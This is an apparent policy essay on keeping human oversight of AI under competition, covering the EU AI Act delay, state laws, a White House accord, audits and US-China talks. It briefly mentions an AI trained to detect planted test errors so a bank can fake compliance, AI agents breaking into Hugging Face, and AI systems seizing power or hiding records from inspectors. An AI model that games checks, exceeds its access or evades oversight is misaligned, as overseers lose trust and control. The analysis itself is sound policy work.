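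Inspectors could also plant errors to test attention directly, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests firms do for themselves. Suppose a regulator slips ten faulty loan decisions into a bank's files, and the bank passes if its officers catch at least five. Officers who read every file and catch four errors in five will pass 99.4 per cent of the time. If they read only one file in ten and sign the rest, they have an 8 per cent chance of catching each planted error and pass about once in 1,700 tests. A dishonest bank could train an AI system to spot the planted files and send only those to its officers, so the errors would have to look like real ones. But the test costs little, and it would let rivals trust that a bank is performing a duty it could otherwise easily fake.

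### Why common rules might come first

The case for starting with politics is that part of the cost of caution exists only because others are less cautious. The bank, for example, loses $10 of business by taking a day, and a rule for all lenders would remove that loss. The rule would also help boards that act out of fear, since a board has no reason to get rid of its loan officers first if it knows its rivals must keep theirs.

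A national rule can often bind all the competitors in a market without a treaty, because much competition is local. A lender in Lyon competes for the same borrowers as other lenders in France, and European law can bind all of them, including American banks that lend there. The European Union's AI Act similarly applies to anyone who supplies an AI system for use in the EU, wherever the supplier is based. Foreign rivals are a larger problem for industries that sell worldwide, such as software, and especially for armies, whose rivals are all foreign.

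But legislators also have to want the rule, and they compete with legislators elsewhere. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a version of the production web in which countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries then loosen theirs too. Europe and the American states have only partly followed this pattern since 2024.

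### The European delay

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. High-risk uses include judging whether an individual is creditworthy, so the article would cover a system that assesses a plumber borrowing in her own name, but probably not one that assesses a company.

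These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, which the European Commission at first refused. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that would tell firms how to comply were late, and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. It also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to cut the cost of regulation and make European firms more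 competitive.

Late standards would have been a good reason for delay even if Europe had no competitors, since a bank can't easily meet a requirement that nobody has spelled out. Competition probably made the decision easier. But the EU postponed the duties rather than repealing them, and the same law banned AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented. If the EU delays the duties again in 2027 even though the standards are ready, competition will be the better explanation.

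### American states

Something similar happened in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down, and it would have exposed the developers to lawsuits over serious harm. The reason he gave was that the bill singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. He began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

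New York then passed a related law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. States can evidently copy each other's rules as well as undercut them, though the rule that spread was the cheaper one for companies. Neither state's law requires a person to approve any particular decision. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that differing state rules would hold American companies back.

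### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement with AI companies. Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

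Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord, which begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to the opposite of coordination, because a company that keeps its promise gets no assurance that the others will keep theirs, and no right to slow down with them. The accord's controls deal mainly with models that behave in ways their makers don't want, such as breaking into computers, so they suit the design explanation much better than the selection explanation.

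Each company's audits cover only its own models, so the remaining audits would still be useful if one of the six signatories left. But Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models and have not signed. A signatory whose audits turned out to be slow and expensive would have a reason to cut them back while those two companies did without audits.

The choice of auditor may be the weakest point. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single method of testing. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will compete for clients, and a lenient one may win more work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random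 selection of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

Applying the same changes to AI audits would require no new knowledge about AI. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law could assign the auditors.

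So far the accord has produced commitments on paper. Officials met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. If a company misses these dates and nothing happens to it, the others will learn that the commitments are not enforced.

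### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between American companies leaves China out. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

The channel doesn't require either country to hold back, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raises the possibility that if the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. If each government could ask the other before reacting, a later agreement would also be less likely to collapse over a false suspicion of cheating. An investor quoted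 in the same article wanted to know how the two governments would define an "incident" and who would answer in each country.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi Jinping called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)), but said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). These could range from shared tests to a telephone line. Another meeting is expected in Miami in December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

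The two governments keep competing while they talk. On 16 November the United States tightened its rules on advanced AI chips to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres outside China. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. The rule took effect on the day of the summit. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tightened the rules further.

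Export controls could help or hinder an agreement. A longer American lead gives American developers more time to be careful, but also gives China less reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, members agreed to restrict trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. Staying out became expensive, and eventually every country joined. The countries that control the supply of advanced chips could similarly offer them only to states that accept inspection. Trump has instead suggested selling China one of Nvidia's chips in two or three years, when it is no longer the most advanced.

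A treaty can also protect the first country to sign by taking effect only when the other leading countries have joined. Any leading country that refuses then keeps the treaty from taking effect. Such a clause doesn't make anyone join, but it removes the common excuse that a country that signs would have to hold back alone.

### Why technical work might come first

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues for putting technical work first because some dangers would give less warning than others. He argues that by the time AI systems try to seize power, or a few people use AI to stage a coup, it may be too late to respond, so people need to work on those dangers now. He expects a gradual loss of influence to leave time to respond, so he suggests putting off most of the work on it.

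He also objects that many of the remedies in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues lean towards stopping AI from replacing people, even when there is strong evidence that the AI is aligned. On this view, a law that protects loan officers could make lending worse for everyone else.

Another reason to put technical work first is that many political remedies depend on it. AI tools might make an agreement possible, but only if they are aligned. An inspector who uses AI to search a rival's training records needs to know that the AI isn't hiding anything, and a government that asks an AI adviser whether to trust a treaty needs an honest answer.

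Davidson is right that people will have very strong incentives to act if everyone is losing power, but the weak point in his argument is that they may be less able to act if they wait until then. Workers can bargain by threatening to strike only while someone needs their labour. Skills also disappear. If a tenth of the people who know how to review a loan retire or forget how each year, and nobody trains replacements, half of them will be gone in under seven years. A legislature could still require human review, but the banks would have few people to do it.

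*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how long this would take. Without safeguards, human institutions lost the ability to recover after 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a formal way to contest AI decisions only delayed the loss to 25 to 35 years. This is weak evidence, because the paper assumes most of what drives the result, including that institutions will treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck. Sahoo proposes protecting some inefficiency by law, for example by guaranteeing the budgets of bodies that plan for the long term. A country that did so would be less efficient than rivals that didn't, which is the same problem faced by a bank that keeps its officers when no other bank does.

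A government could accept Davidson's priorities and still prepare. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. The government could publish these figures every year and pay to keep a reserve of trained reviewers, so that it still had people to call on if the figures rose quickly. Both measures would cost little compared with stopping automation.

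### Moving the problem to the state

Kulveit and colleagues warn those who would rely on government instead that a state gains economic power over the people it supports after they lose their wages to AI. Rivalry with other states also pushes it to delegate its own decisions to AI.

The same applies to rules on human oversight. A regulator that has to check millions of loan reviews will want to use AI for the same reasons as the bank. A government may also exempt itself from the rules. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Europe could end up requiring a person to check a loan decision but not the choice of a military target.

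A state that can order every company to keep people in charge can also order a company to remove its safeguards. The American government showed in its treatment of Anthropic that it will put heavy pressure on a supplier that limits military use of its technology. Giving it more power over AI developers, or merging them into one public project, would make such pressure harder to resist.

This is a strong reason for governments to be careful about how they intervene, but not for leaving the matter to the market, which can't relieve competitive pressure by itself. Some remedies give the state less new power than others. Under a liability law, a borrower can bring her own case before a judge, and a minister who loses interest can't easily stop her. Public audit results let unions, newspapers and rival companies judge for themselves. Both remedies depend on independent courts and a free press,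 but many countries already have those, and neither remedy requires a new agency with the power to approve every AI system.

Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. The remedies they list include faster democratic processes and better tools for forecasting and bargaining, which are closer to research topics than to policies.

### What should come first

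Critch calls interventions on AI systems and interventions on competition "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary". He compares the two views of the problem to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body at different levels. He is probably right, but a government still has to decide which to fund first, and that depends on how much oversight costs and what the winner of the competition gets.

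Where human oversight costs little, good design and liability may be enough to preserve it. If having an officer read one file in twenty costs a bank a dollar per loan, the bank doesn't need a treaty to protect it. Cheaper review might remove even that cost, and liability for its mistakes would give the bank its own reasons to keep reviewing files. The state would only have to keep the courts working to enforce that liability.

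If oversight is expensive but the rivals are all in one country, the first remedy is a rule that applies to all of them. Technical work supports the rule, mainly by making compliance hard to fake. The planted errors would matter more than another improvement to the lending system, because without them a dishonest bank could take business from an honest one while both reported full compliance.

The order changes again when the prize is decisive and cheating is hard to see, as may be true of the most advanced AI research and some weapons. Verification then has to come first, followed by the agreement that relies on it. In the repeated game, even patient rivals break a promise if they gain enough by cheating and the others take too long to notice. An agreement signed before anyone could check it would give an advantage to whoever broke it first, and might leave the world worse off than no agreement.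 Since verification equipment takes years to develop and test, governments would have to start paying for it before they knew whether their rivals would sign.

Coordination among rivals will do little to limit delegation to AI if rivalry is only a small part of what drives it. A monopoly bank that wants a smaller payroll, or a government that wants an obedient police force, has reason to delegate even without competitors. Only a domestic law, or voters and owners who object, would restrain them.

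In some decisions, loan officers may eventually add nothing to accuracy. Liability would then give lenders a reason to remove them, making review cheaper would serve no purpose, and a fair test with planted errors would show that the officers weren't helping. The remaining reason to keep them would be to have someone who could notice and object if the system, or the people who instruct it, began to pursue something the public didn't want. No individual lender earns anything by providing that protection, so the public would have to require it or pay for it.
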